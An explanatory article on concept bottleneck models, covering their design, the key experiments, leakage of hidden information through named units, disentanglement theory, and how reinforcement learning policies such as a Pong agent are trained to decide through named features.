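# Concept bottlenecks: making a network decide through named features

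## What is a bottleneck of named features?

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network where each unit represents a feature that people named beforehand. Everything that influences the network's output must pass through this layer. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Most networks go directly from raw data to an answer, and the numbers they compute in between have no agreed meaning. A concept bottleneck fixes the meaning of the numbers at one point in the computation. For example, one unit might hold the height of a ball or the colour of a wing. A person can then read the feature values behind a decision and change them.

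### Two functions in a row

The concept predictor, g, takes an observation x, such as a photograph or a game screen, and returns a list of concept values, c = g(x). A second function, f, takes that list and returns the output, y = f(c), which may be the name of a bird or a move in a game. The whole network computes f(g(x)), and f never receives x itself. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and a simple way to build it. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a penalty during training whenever a unit's value differs from the true value of its concept.

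The video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, shows how small a bottleneck can be. One colour frame of the Atari version has 210 rows and 160 columns of pixels with three colour values each, which makes 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 numbers. The bottleneck might pass on only six: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical speed, and the vertical positions of the two paddles. A single frame does not show speed, so g needs at least two successive frames to calculate it. g discards the score display and the background colour.

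The two parts usually differ greatly in size. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on the design, describes g, the part that finds the concepts, as typically a large network, and f as often no more than a weighted sum. The model is therefore only partly transparent. A person can see that the network puts the ball at height 60 and what follows from that, but how g arrived at 60 is as hard to see as in any other network.

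The design also assumes that once the concept values are known, the observation holds no further information about the right answer, which the survey writes as y ⊥ x | c. Six numbers come close to satisfying this assumption for Pong, but no list of reasonable length does for a photograph of a living room. When the list omits information needed for the answer, the network loses accuracy, or its units begin to carry information that their names do not cover, which researchers call leakage.

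### When the output is an action

Koh and colleagues predicted labels, such as a species or a disease grade. A game-playing program has to choose moves, a problem studied in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error using a numerical signal of success. Several terms from reinforcement learning appear below.

The state s is the full situation at one moment, and the observation x is what the program sees of it. An action a is one of the available moves, which in Pong are up, down and stay. A policy π assigns each action a probability in each state, written π(a | s). In a policy with a concept bottleneck, f is the policy head and f(g(x)) gives these probabilities. The reward r is the signal of success. In Pong it is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 at every other step.

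Since most steps bring no reward at all, a program that looked only one step ahead would learn nothing from them. Training therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the ball is about to pass above the paddle, "up" and "down" both earn a reward of 0 at that step, but "up" has the higher action value. Training a policy through a bottleneck is harder than training a classifier because nobody labels each frame with the right move, as someone labels each bird photograph with the right species.

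### Hard and soft concepts

Many concepts have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the wing is red. For each of these, the concept predictor computes a raw score, the logit ℓ, which can be any real number. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. If the concept is hard, the network rounds this probability and passes on 1, and if it is soft, the network passes on 0.88. Some networks skip the conversion and pass on the logit itself. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms slightly more narrowly, with "hard" also implying that g and f were trained separately and "soft" that they were trained together.

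Soft values preserve uncertainty, which f can use, and most published systems use continuous values of some kind, according to Knab and colleagues. These values are harder to interpret than they look, because a value near 0 for "outdoors" may mean that the evidence is weak, that there is positive evidence of an indoor scene, or that the picture is inconclusive.

Two scores describe how well such a network works. Task accuracy measures how often f(g(x)) matches the correct output, or how close it comes. Concept accuracy measures how closely g(x) matches the concept labels, averaged over the concepts. A network with low concept accuracy has units that do not match their names. High concept accuracy can be misleading. Koh and colleagues point out that a network can score well through accidental regularities in the test data. Parisini and colleagues show a hard and a soft network with practically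 equal concept accuracy, although the soft one leaks.

### Intervention

Intervening on a concept means overwriting its value by hand and rerunning f to get a new decision. The observation and the weights stay the same.

Suppose a simple Pong policy subtracts the paddle's height from the ball's height and moves the paddle up if the result is positive and down if it is negative. The concept predictor outputs a ball height of 60 and a paddle height of 90, so the difference is −30 and the paddle moves down. A person watching the screen sees that the ball is really at 130, replaces the 60, and runs the policy head again. The difference is now 130 − 90 = 40, and the paddle moves up, so the fault was in the concept predictor. If the predictor had output 130 and the paddle had still moved down, the fault would have been in the policy head. The person can also enter false values to test the policy.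 A ball height of 80 still produces "down" and one of 100 produces "up", which shows that the policy's output switches somewhere between those heights.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that fails to detect a sparrow's striped chest and predicts the wrong species. When a user switches "striped chest" on, the label becomes correct.

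An intervention changes the network's value for a concept and does not show what would happen if the thing itself changed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies knee arthritis but does not cause it. Reducing the swelling would not cure the patient, but correcting the network's value for swelling can improve its diagnosis.

### From face attributes to bottleneck models

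In 2009, before the idea had its name, Kumar, Berg and colleagues used it in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as "smiling", "bald" and "wearing hat", and a final classifier whose only input was the two resulting lists of scores. Online workers supplied more than 125,000 confirmed labels within a month for under $5,000. The attribute classifiers ranged in accuracy from 64% for wavy hair to more than 95% for smiling, but the full system made 24% fewer errors than the best earlier method on a standard test. Kumar and colleagues also built a second set of features for visual cues that can't be described concisely, by measuring how closely a mouth or a nose resembles that of certain reference people. These features did slightly better than the named attributes, with 26%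 fewer errors than the earlier method, and combining the two sets raised the reduction to 32%, a sign that a list of describable features leaves something out.

*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) uses named features for a different purpose, to recognise kinds of object for which no training pictures exist. It uses a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with various animals. With this table, a system that can detect stripes and hooves can, in principle, pick out a zebra without having seen one. Lampert and colleagues report that their attribute layer made this possible.

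Networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate than both approaches, and researchers came to believe that using named features reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether that was still true.

Koh and colleagues used two collections of images. The first contains 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The task is to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, and the concepts are ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "the wing is black". The concept labels for the birds came from crowdworkers and were unreliable, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that the majority of labels assigned to that species. They trained bottleneck networks in three orders and, for comparison, a similar standard network without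 concept labels. The ranges in the table cover all three orders.

| Measure (lower is better) | Bottleneck networks | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Knee grade, typical error in grades | 0.418–0.435 | 0.441 |
| Bird species, share wrong | 19.9–24.3% | 17.5% |
| Knee concepts, typical error | 0.53–0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bird concepts, share wrong | 3.1–3.4% | 9.3% |
| Bird species on changed backgrounds, share wrong | 48.2–49.6% | 62.7% |

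On the X-rays, the bottleneck networks performed as well as the standard network, and one version needed only about a quarter of the training data to do so. On the birds, they were between two and seven percentage points less accurate. The standard network has no concept units, so for the concept rows Koh and colleagues trained a linear probe, which estimates each concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. The probes did clearly worse than units that had learned the concepts from the start. For the last row, they pasted each species onto one type of background during training and reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck networks relied less on the background, because each concept occurs in many species and therefore appears against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to have the same effect.

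Why a bottleneck should ever help accuracy is less obvious. Koh and colleagues offer a calculation for the simplest case, in which every relation is linear and g and f learn separately. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the target. With very many training examples, the avoidable error of the bottleneck network, divided by that of the standard network, is at most

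(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise a tenth as large as target noise, this comes to 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. The favourable case is therefore a small number of concepts that can be measured cleanly. Pong seems to fit this case better than bird plumage does, though its pixels and actions do not follow a linear formula.

In their more novel experiments, Koh and colleagues tested intervention, using an oracle, a program that looks up the true concept value, in place of a human expert. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected whole groups of related concepts at once, since a person who sees that a wing is red also knows that it is not black. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) counts 28 underlying properties behind the 112 concepts. A large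 gain required correcting several groups, partly because the oracle supplied them in random order. Both results are somewhat optimistic because the oracle never errs. The bird result is more so because the oracle also gives every bird of a species the same concept values.

When training put very little weight on the concept labels of the X-rays, correcting the concepts made the predicted grade slightly less accurate. Koh and colleagues also found that interventions helped less when they replaced the X-ray network's three-layer f with a single weighted sum, which is far easier to read, although accuracy before intervention was about the same. They had no explanation for this. The result suggests that a model that is easier to read can be harder to correct.

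### The field in 2026 and its three promises

The survey by Knab and colleagues lists two papers for 2020 and fifty for 2025. More than 80% of them deal only with images, and nearly all deal with classification. Many newer systems get concept labels from a model trained on images and text instead of from people. The survey cites only one extension to reinforcement learning, by Delfosse and colleagues in 2024, so there is much less evidence on policies than on classifiers. Knab and colleagues also find no standard way to measure whether a unit represents the concept it is named after, and few careful studies with real users.

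In the Pong example, the design is meant to let a person do three things. The person can understand a decision, because the policy head's only input is the six concept values. When the paddle moves the wrong way, the person can trace the mistake to a wrong concept value or to the policy head misusing correct ones. If a value is wrong, the person can correct it and get a better action without retraining. All three depend on each unit representing the concept it is named after, and the first two also require a policy head simple enough to follow.

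Correction has had the most direct test with people. In two experiments with 705 participants, Bogani and colleagues had some classify emails as honest or fraudulent and others tell two species of sparrow apart. Editing concepts did not help with the emails, whose concepts ("time pressure", "operational tone") are matters of judgement. On the sparrows, participants who could edit concepts reached 83% accuracy, against 79% for those who saw only the network's answer, a difference too small to rule out chance. About a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding them raised the figure to 86% and made the difference statistically significant, but the people who chose to edit may also have been more attentive. The sparrow task also used still photographs, whereas in Pong a corrected value fixes one move and the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later.

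## How does it differ from an ordinary autoencoder?

An autoencoder also forces its input through a narrow layer, and a diagram of one looks much like a diagram of a concept bottleneck. The difference lies in what training rewards. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which turns an observation x into a short list of numbers, the code z, and a decoder D, which rebuilds x from z as well as it can. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt observation, summed over all pixels:

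‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The formula contains no labels, so unlabelled frames are enough to train on. A concept bottleneck minimises a different sum:

error(f(g(x)), y) + λ · error(g(x), c*)

Here y is the correct output, c* are the concept labels, and λ sets the weight given to the labels. When the network is a policy, a term that favours a high return replaces the first term.

The two objectives preserve different information. In Pong, the ball covers only a few of the frame's 33,600 pixels, and the score digits cover many more. An autoencoder with a very small code can therefore reduce its error more by storing the score than the ball, even though the next move depends on the ball. The six-concept bottleneck for Pong keeps the ball and drops the score. But *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that networks trained only to predict labels often lose rare or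 subtle features, so it builds its bottleneck on the internal code of an image generator.

### Why a small code does not name itself

An autoencoder with two code units, trained on a simplified Pong in which only the ball's height and the paddle's height change, could store the ball's height in one unit and the paddle's height in the other. It could also store their sum and their difference. With the ball at 130 and the paddle at 90, the sum-and-difference code is 220 and 40, and the decoder recovers the heights as (220 + 40)/2 = 130 and (220 − 40)/2 = 90. Both codes rebuild every frame equally well, so training on reconstruction error does not favor the first.

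The same holds for any number of units. If the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix W, and R is any matrix that has an inverse, then

W z = (W R⁻¹)(R z)

so a decoder with the weights W R⁻¹ produces the same output from the mixed code R z. A deeper decoder can undo more complicated mixtures as well.

Mixing matters when someone wants to intervene. Adding 20 to the first unit of the sum-and-difference code moves the ball and the paddle by 10 each. A linear probe could still recover the ball's height by taking half the sum of the two units. But Koh and colleagues point out that even when a combination of units predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the network's value for that concept alone.

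Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in large language models. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, they trained autoencoders with different built-in assumptions about geometry on the models' internal values. The autoencoders recovered the same subspace, meaning the same overall set of directions in the data, but used different individual elements to describe it. Reconstruction constrained which information the code kept much more than it constrained how the units divided that information.

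### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Researchers call a code disentangled when a change in one underlying factor, such as the height of the ball, changes only one unit. The variational autoencoder was for several years the main tool for finding such codes without labels. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each unit, and its decoder works from values drawn at random with that mean and spread. A penalty keeps the draws close to a fixed distribution, the prior, in which the units are usually independent. Researchers hoped that pushing the units towards independence would separate the factors.

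Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this pressure cannot be enough by itself. Their theorem starts from two or more factors z₁, …, z_n whose joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_n), which means that they are independent. It then states that infinitely many one-to-one mappings T exist with two properties:

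- T(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂T_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j almost everywhere, so changing any one factor changes every entry of T(z).

This can happen with bell curves. If the two heights are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, then their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow that same curve. Either pair therefore satisfies a prior that requires independent bell curves. The theorem also covers distributions without this rotational symmetry, such as uniform ones.

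Now suppose a method finds a code that perfectly separates the true factors z. The same data could also have come from true factors T(z), through a process that first undoes T and then draws the images. Both possibilities produce the same images with the same frequencies. Because the method receives only images, it returns the same code in both cases, so the code is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

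The proof assumes continuous, independent factors but does not restrict the model or the process that generates the data. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. They stress that the task may still be possible in practice. Real data may have structure that a suitable architecture favours, and researchers call such built-in preferences inductive biases. The theorem shows that success requires inductive biases or labels.

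To test how far the usual biases go, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each. They scored the results against the true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random starting point. The researchers could not reliably identify the good models using scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error. Settings that had worked on one data set beat or matched a random choice on another only 59% of the time with the same measure of disentanglement, and 55% of the time with a different one.

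Even if a code were perfectly disentangled, a person would still have to work out what each unit stands for. A few labels help with both problems. The follow-up paper *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that very few labels were enough to identify the good models, even when the labels were noisy, and that adding the labels to the training objective worked better still. Labels for only some of the factors also helped, which matters for a policy whose designers cannot name everything on the screen.

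### Giving a unit its meaning through the order of the pictures

A unit can also be tied to a name by sorting the training pictures instead of labelling them, as Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) did in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*. A graphics program turns a short description of a scene into an image, and they trained a variational autoencoder to recover such a description from the image. It encodes a picture of 150 × 150 pixels as 200 numbers. The first three are meant to hold the horizontal angle of a face, its vertical angle and the direction of the light. The other 197 together hold everything else, such as identity and expression.

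The researchers generated faces from a 3D model in batches of 20, and each batch varied either one of the three named factors or everything except them. Take a batch in which one face turns from left to right under fixed light. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes a code for each of the 20 pictures.
2. The training program replaces every unit except the first with its average over the batch.
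3. The decoder rebuilds the pictures from these altered codes. Only the first unit still differs from picture to picture, so the error can fall only if that unit follows the angle.
4. When training corrects the encoder, the first unit receives the normal correction. The others receive a push towards their batch average, about a hundredth as strong, so that they learn to stay constant while the face turns.

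Nobody gives the network the angle itself. After training on about 12,000 batches, the units followed the true angles and light directions reasonably well on test pictures, although the unit for the horizontal angle had a break at the point where the face looks straight ahead. Changing one unit made the network redraw a face from a new direction. The researchers repeated the experiment with images of 1,357 chairs, keeping about 150 of them for testing. The network could turn some of the unseen chairs smoothly but drew others correctly at only a few angles.

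The evidence for controlled redrawing is mostly example pictures, and the method needs a source that can vary one thing at a time, such as a renderer rather than a camera in an ordinary street. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) studied a related kind of weak label, where the trainer knows which attribute differs between two images but not by how much. Reconstruction could still fail to separate the attributes when the code had too many dimensions, and the paper concludes that, in general, a model is not guaranteed to separate all of them.

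### Labels for part of the code

*Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, classifies the inverse graphics network as a semi-supervised variational autoencoder. Most of these models use ordinary labels but need them for only some of the data. A typical example splits the code for a handwritten digit into one part for the digit's identity (0 to 9) and another for handwriting style. *Inducing Interpretable Representations with Variational Autoencoders* (2016) notes that the split alone does not guarantee that each part stores only the intended information. The style units could also store the digit's identity.

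With a small number of labelled pictures, an autoencoder can be trained so that part of its code represents a named feature, such as the digit a picture shows. For a labelled picture, training treats both the picture and the digit as known. For an unlabelled one, it sums over all ten digits, weighting each by its probability. An extra term trains the encoder to classify the labelled pictures. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models* (2017) generalises the approach to codes in which a designer specifies what some parts mean and how they depend on one another, and training determines the rest.

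There are two common ways to bring a label into the code, which *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls label replacement and label loss. With label replacement, the decoder receives the true label in place of the encoder's value, so on labelled examples the named unit passes it nothing beyond the label. With label loss, the decoder receives the encoder's own value, and training penalises that value's distance from the label. The value may still differ slightly from the label, and the decoder can learn to use the difference.

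### Concept bottleneck autoencoders

An image generator turns random numbers into a picture, and its intermediate values have no names either. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), which applies concept bottlenecks to molecules, describes the usual remedy as turning the internal values z first into named concepts c and then into the output x.

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, found a way to do this that takes little compute. (The first author is Akshay Kulkarni, not the Tejas Kulkarni of the inverse graphics network.) They cut a finished generator in two, left both halves unchanged, and trained a small autoencoder to sit between them. Its encoder turns the generator's intermediate values into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into values that the second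 half can use. With eight yes-or-no concepts for faces, the code holds 16 named numbers, two per concept (such as "smiling" and "not smiling"), plus 40 unnamed ones. The unnamed numbers are a side channel, which the design needs because eight facts about a face are not enough to redraw it.

Training combines three kinds of penalty. A reconstruction penalty keeps the rebuilt values and pictures close to the originals. A label penalty ties the named numbers to the output of a separate classifier. Intervention penalties train the decoder to respond correctly when somebody changes a concept by hand, which the first two do not do. The program swaps the numbers for "smiling" and "not smiling" and decodes the result. One penalty applies if the classifier does not detect the new value in the picture, and another applies if the encoder does not recover it from the decoded values.

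The table shows the effect of the intervention penalties when all the labels came from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Among pictures that lacked a concept, intervention success is the share in which another classifier found the concept after the swap.

| Penalties used | Concept accuracy | Intervention success |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and labels | 59.3% | 6.5% |
| The same, plus the check on the picture | 57.8% | 10.0% |
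| The same, plus the check by the encoder | 58.3% | 13.0% |
| All of them | 67.3% | 20.6% |

Better labels mattered more. With labels from classifiers trained on human annotations, interventions succeeded 33% of the time even without the intervention penalties, and 40% of the time with every penalty.

A unit can reflect a concept accurately and still have little control over the output. In a test of the concept male/female, online workers agreed with the encoder's reading of 94% of the pictures. But when the researchers changed the value to "female", the workers saw a woman in only 18% of the new pictures. For smiling, the figures were 86% and 77%. One possible explanation is that the 40 unnamed numbers also carry cues to gender, which the decoder uses. The intervention penalties discourage this, because a swap leaves the unnamed numbers unchanged, but they do not rule it out. Kulkarni, Yan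 and colleagues also acknowledge that their success measure ignores side effects, such as hair that changes when a smile is added.

These limits carry over to later work that uses the design as a tool. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a concept bottleneck autoencoder with 15 bird concepts to alter pictures for testing how stable classifiers are. In the earlier experiments, swaps on bird pictures of 256 × 256 pixels produced the intended concept only 10.5% of the time. The two studies did not use all the same concepts, but some of the altered birds may have changed less than their codes did.

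### Hiding one bit inside another

In all these designs, a penalty ties a unit to its name, while the reconstruction error rewards any extra information the unit can carry. Hoagy Cunningham isolated this conflict in an experiment with random bits, described in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, a research plan posted online. Each input has 2N bits, but the code has only N units. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error (the mean squared difference between the input and its reconstruction) and a naming penalty (the mean squared difference between the N units and the first N bits). The penalty pushes each unit to equal the bit in the same position. The remaining N bits have no units assigned to them.

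The autoencoder learned to store them anyway. It kept each unit close to its bit and encoded the second half of the input in small deviations from those values.

A made-up case with two bits and one unit shows why this pays. Let b₁ be the bit that the unit should represent and b₂ the bit without a unit. An honest code is z = b₁. The decoder then rebuilds b₁ exactly and can do no better than guess 0.5 for b₂, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on that bit, or 0.125 averaged over the two. Now let the encoder use

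z = b₁ + 0.1 · b₂

The four possible inputs produce four different codes, 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, so the decoder can reconstruct each input exactly, and the reconstruction error falls from 0.125 to zero. The naming penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 when b₂ is 1, which happens half the time, so it averages 0.005. The total falls from 0.125 to 0.005, but anyone who rounds the unit to a bit would see nothing wrong.

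Raising the weight of the naming penalty does not remove the incentive to hide a bit. If the weight is a hundred times as large, a deviation of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, which is more than the hidden bit saves, but a deviation of 0.01 adds only 0.005, which is less than it saves. A smaller deviation is always available as long as the network computes precisely enough. Rounding the unit to 0 or 1 before the decoder receives it would destroy the hidden bit, as would adding random noise much larger than the deviation.

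### Many decoders against one encoder

Cunningham's own remedy relies on hiding schemes being arbitrary. He trained eight autoencoders separately. Training pushed all eight to represent the first N bits in the same way, but not to hide the others in the same way. One might use b₁ + 0.1 · b₂ and another b₁ − 0.1 · b₂. He then froze the eight decoders and trained a new encoder from scratch, with a randomly chosen decoder for each batch. A deviation that one decoder interprets correctly will cause errors in another, so the new encoder can rely only on what the decoders have in common.

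The new encoder quickly learned to communicate the first half of the bits but mostly failed to communicate the second. On the second half, the error was higher than a constant guess would give, which Cunningham found somewhat strange. This may be because the frozen decoders had learned to give definite answers. A random answer of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a constant guess of 0.5. The effect did not appear when he retrained decoders instead.

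The method also worked when the naming penalty applied to fewer than one in fifty examples, and only to inputs with few 1s. The new encoder extended the naming rule to inputs on which training had never enforced it. This is encouraging for cases where people can label only a small, unrepresentative part of the data, though copying a bit is about the easiest rule to extend. In this toy setting, stopping training early would have had a similar effect, because the autoencoders learned the named bits much faster than the hidden ones. Cunningham did not expect the difference in speed to be as large in more complex settings.

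He lists four weaknesses:

- The setup is hard to get right, and several configurations failed, including ones with encoders that were too weak.
- It always requires several autoencoders.
- The encoders may not extend the naming rule far enough to be useful.
- Separate networks may settle on the same hiding scheme, in which case the remedy would mistake hidden information for legitimate meaning.

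The last of these turned out to be a problem. In April 2023, Cunningham reported in *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* that bird classifiers started from the same pretrained image network encoded extra information about the species in their concept units. They did so in very similar ways from run to run, so one model's classifier could use another's concept values. Networks trained from scratch did not share a scheme, but they were far less accurate. Mixing concept values from different models had a second flaw. A small network could identify which of two models had produced a list of values with 82% to 98% accuracy, so a classifier trained on both could learn separate rules for each. The many-decoders remedy is therefore weakest with pretrained networks, which also performed best.

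### Adding reconstruction to a policy

A designer could attach a decoder to the bottleneck of a policy and minimise three terms together:

task error + λ · concept error + μ · ‖x − D(g(x))‖²

The added term helps by penalising the concept predictor for discarding visible information and by providing a training signal on every frame, including the great majority in Pong that bring no reward. It also lets people inspect the code by changing the value for the ball's height, running the decoder, and checking whether the ball moves in the picture and everything else stays in place.

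Even if the decoder produced a good picture, the policy head might treat the value differently, because the two are separate functions of the same code. The policy head could react to a deviation of 0.01 that makes no visible difference to the picture.

Reconstruction would not make each unit match a named feature either. Without the concept error, the policy could end up with the sum and difference of the two heights instead of the heights themselves, and the policy head would work just as well. The simple Pong policy needs the difference, so a task can favour an unnamed mixture over the named features.

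The term could also make the units less pure. The six Pong concepts do not include the score, so a decoder that receives only those six values gets the digits wrong on most frames. The concept predictor can reduce that error by encoding the score in small deviations in, say, the paddle's position, for the same reason that the bit b₂ ended up in the code for b₁. Giving the decoder extra unnamed units that the policy head never receives can reduce this incentive. Those units can encode the score, while every decision still passes through the named features. They do not remove the incentive that comes from the task itself, which produces leakage even in classifiers without a decoder.

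Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the amount of information the concept layer holds about the input and try to preserve only what the task needs. Storing the score in the paddle's position would raise the training error under their penalty but lower it under a reconstruction term.

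## How is a policy trained to decide through named features?

Nobody labels each frame with the right move, so a policy's task error has to come from the rewards that follow its own moves. The concept labels serve the same purpose as in a classifier.

### One training step

Most of the work below uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. It trains the policy together with a critic, an extra output V(x) that predicts the return from the current situation. One step of Pong might run as follows:

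1. The program receives the last few frames, x. The ball is really at height 130 and the paddle at 90.
2. The concept predictor outputs 118 for the ball and 90 for the paddle, along with the other four concept values.
3. The policy head turns the six values into probabilities, say 0.7 for "up", 0.2 for "stay" and 0.1 for "down". The program draws "up".
4. The game returns a reward of 0. The program stores the frames, the action, the reward and the true concept values.
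5. Forty steps later the agent wins the point. At γ = 0.99, the return for the stored step is about 0.67. The critic had predicted 0.5, so the move turned out about 0.17 better than expected. This difference is the advantage, A.
6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −A · log π(up | x), which makes "up" more likely in that situation. It also moves the ball unit's output towards 130.

PPO limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and it updates in batches. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) ran eight games of Pong in parallel for 1,024 steps each and then made four passes over the 8,192 stored steps.

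The reward can also make a concept less accurate. Suppose the agent loses the point because of a mistake thirty steps later. The advantage is now negative, so training makes "up" less likely. It can do this by changing the policy head or by lowering the predicted ball height from 118 to 110, further from the true 130. Such errors tend to average out over many games. But if a distorted value reliably brings more reward, the distortion stays unless the penalty for deviating from the concept labels outweighs the extra reward.

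### The joint loss

The weight of the labels is λ in the joint loss, which Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives for policies as

L = L_RL + λ · L_C

L_RL is the loss of whichever reinforcement learning method the designer uses. L_C is the sum of one supervised loss per concept. For a number, such as the ball's height, this is the squared error (ĉ − c*)², where ĉ is the predicted value and c* the label. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. A probability of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13, and a probability of 0.12 gives a loss of 2.12. L_C changes only the concept predictor, so the policy head learns from L_RL alone.

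A simplified calculation shows what λ does. Measure the ball's height in screen heights, and suppose that L_RL falls at a constant rate s as the unit's value rises above the truth. A deviation δ costs λδ² in concept loss. The two pressures balance where 2λδ = s, so

δ = s / (2λ)

With s = 0.02 and λ = 1, the unit's value settles 0.01 screen heights, or about two pixels, above the ball's height. At λ = 10, the deviation is a fifth of a pixel. At λ = 0.01, it is a full screen height, so the unit no longer measures the ball's height.

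As λ approaches zero, the network becomes an ordinary policy whose units have names but no fixed meaning. When λ is very large, the concept predictor learns almost entirely from the labels, and the policy head receives accurate values, but only for the concepts on the list.

No single value of λ suits every task. Measuring the ball in pixels instead of screen heights makes its squared error 44,100 times as large. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds, although 0.01 was the very small weight that made corrections harmful on the X-rays. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still trains classifiers with the same kind of weighted sum.

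### Three training orders

Koh and colleagues compared three training orders, including training both parts at once. The table gives their results for classifiers, where the error on the answer takes the place of the reward.

| Order | Input to the head during training | Does the reward change the concept predictor? | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | No | 0.435 | 24.0% |
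| Sequential | Predictions of a finished concept predictor | No | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions of a concept predictor that is still learning | Yes | 0.418 | 19.9% |

In independent training, the policy head learns from true concept values, which a program can often read from the game's memory. The head receives predicted values only after training. Ye and colleagues trained policies on true values for comparison, and their Pong policy scored 21, the highest possible score. Their seven concepts for Pong therefore contain enough information to achieve a perfect score.

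The weakness of this order is that the head is never trained on wrong values. On the X-rays, the independent network was the least accurate before any correction and the most accurate after the oracle corrected all ten concepts. The mismatch can grow in a game, because a wrong value causes a wrong move, which leads to positions that were rare in training.

Sequential training trains the concept predictor first, then trains the head on its predictions. The head can learn to correct for consistent errors, such as a predicted ball height that is always slightly low. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this order. Its concept predictors trained on 50,000 steps of play and reached at least 95% accuracy on every Pong concept before PPO trained the heads. But the predictor has to learn from frames collected before there is a good policy, and an untrained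 Pong policy produces few long rallies. Ye and colleagues therefore alternate between training the two parts, collecting new labels in each round.

Joint training lets the concepts adapt to the task, which explains its lower error on the birds, but a unit may then come to represent something other than the concept it is named for. Joint training also requires concept values that vary smoothly. If the network rounds a probability to 0 or 1, a small change in the probability usually has no effect on the action, so the reward provides no gradient for adjusting the predictor.

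The jointly trained bird classifier of Koh and colleagues passed on its feature predictions as logits, which are awkward to correct because no particular logit means "yes". For corrections, the researchers used a value near the top of the range seen in training for "yes" and one near the bottom for "no". Passing on probabilities instead made corrections more effective, but the share of birds assigned the wrong species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

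### The choice of policy head

The simplest policy head computes a weighted sum of the concepts for each action. With six concepts and three actions, it has 18 weights and 3 constants, few enough for a person to read. Ye and colleagues use a network with two layers of 64 units, which would have 4,803 weights and constants for the same concepts and actions. The Pong heads in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* have two layers of 256 units, which would bring the total to 68,355.

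Named inputs do not make a function of that size readable. A person can see that the ball is at 130, the paddle is at 90 and the policy chose "up", but the concept layer does not show which values led to that choice or whether it would change if the ball were at 120. Interventions can test such cases one at a time, but six concepts with only ten settings each already give a million combinations.

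A decision tree is easier to follow. It is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a tree for Pong, the first question could be whether the ball is moving towards the paddle. If it is not, the action is "stay". If it is, the next question could be whether the ball is more than five pixels above the paddle, which leads to "up", and the third whether it is more than five pixels below, which leads to "down". At most three questions explain any move. Larger trees are harder to follow, since a tree with twelve levels of questions can have 4,096 endings.

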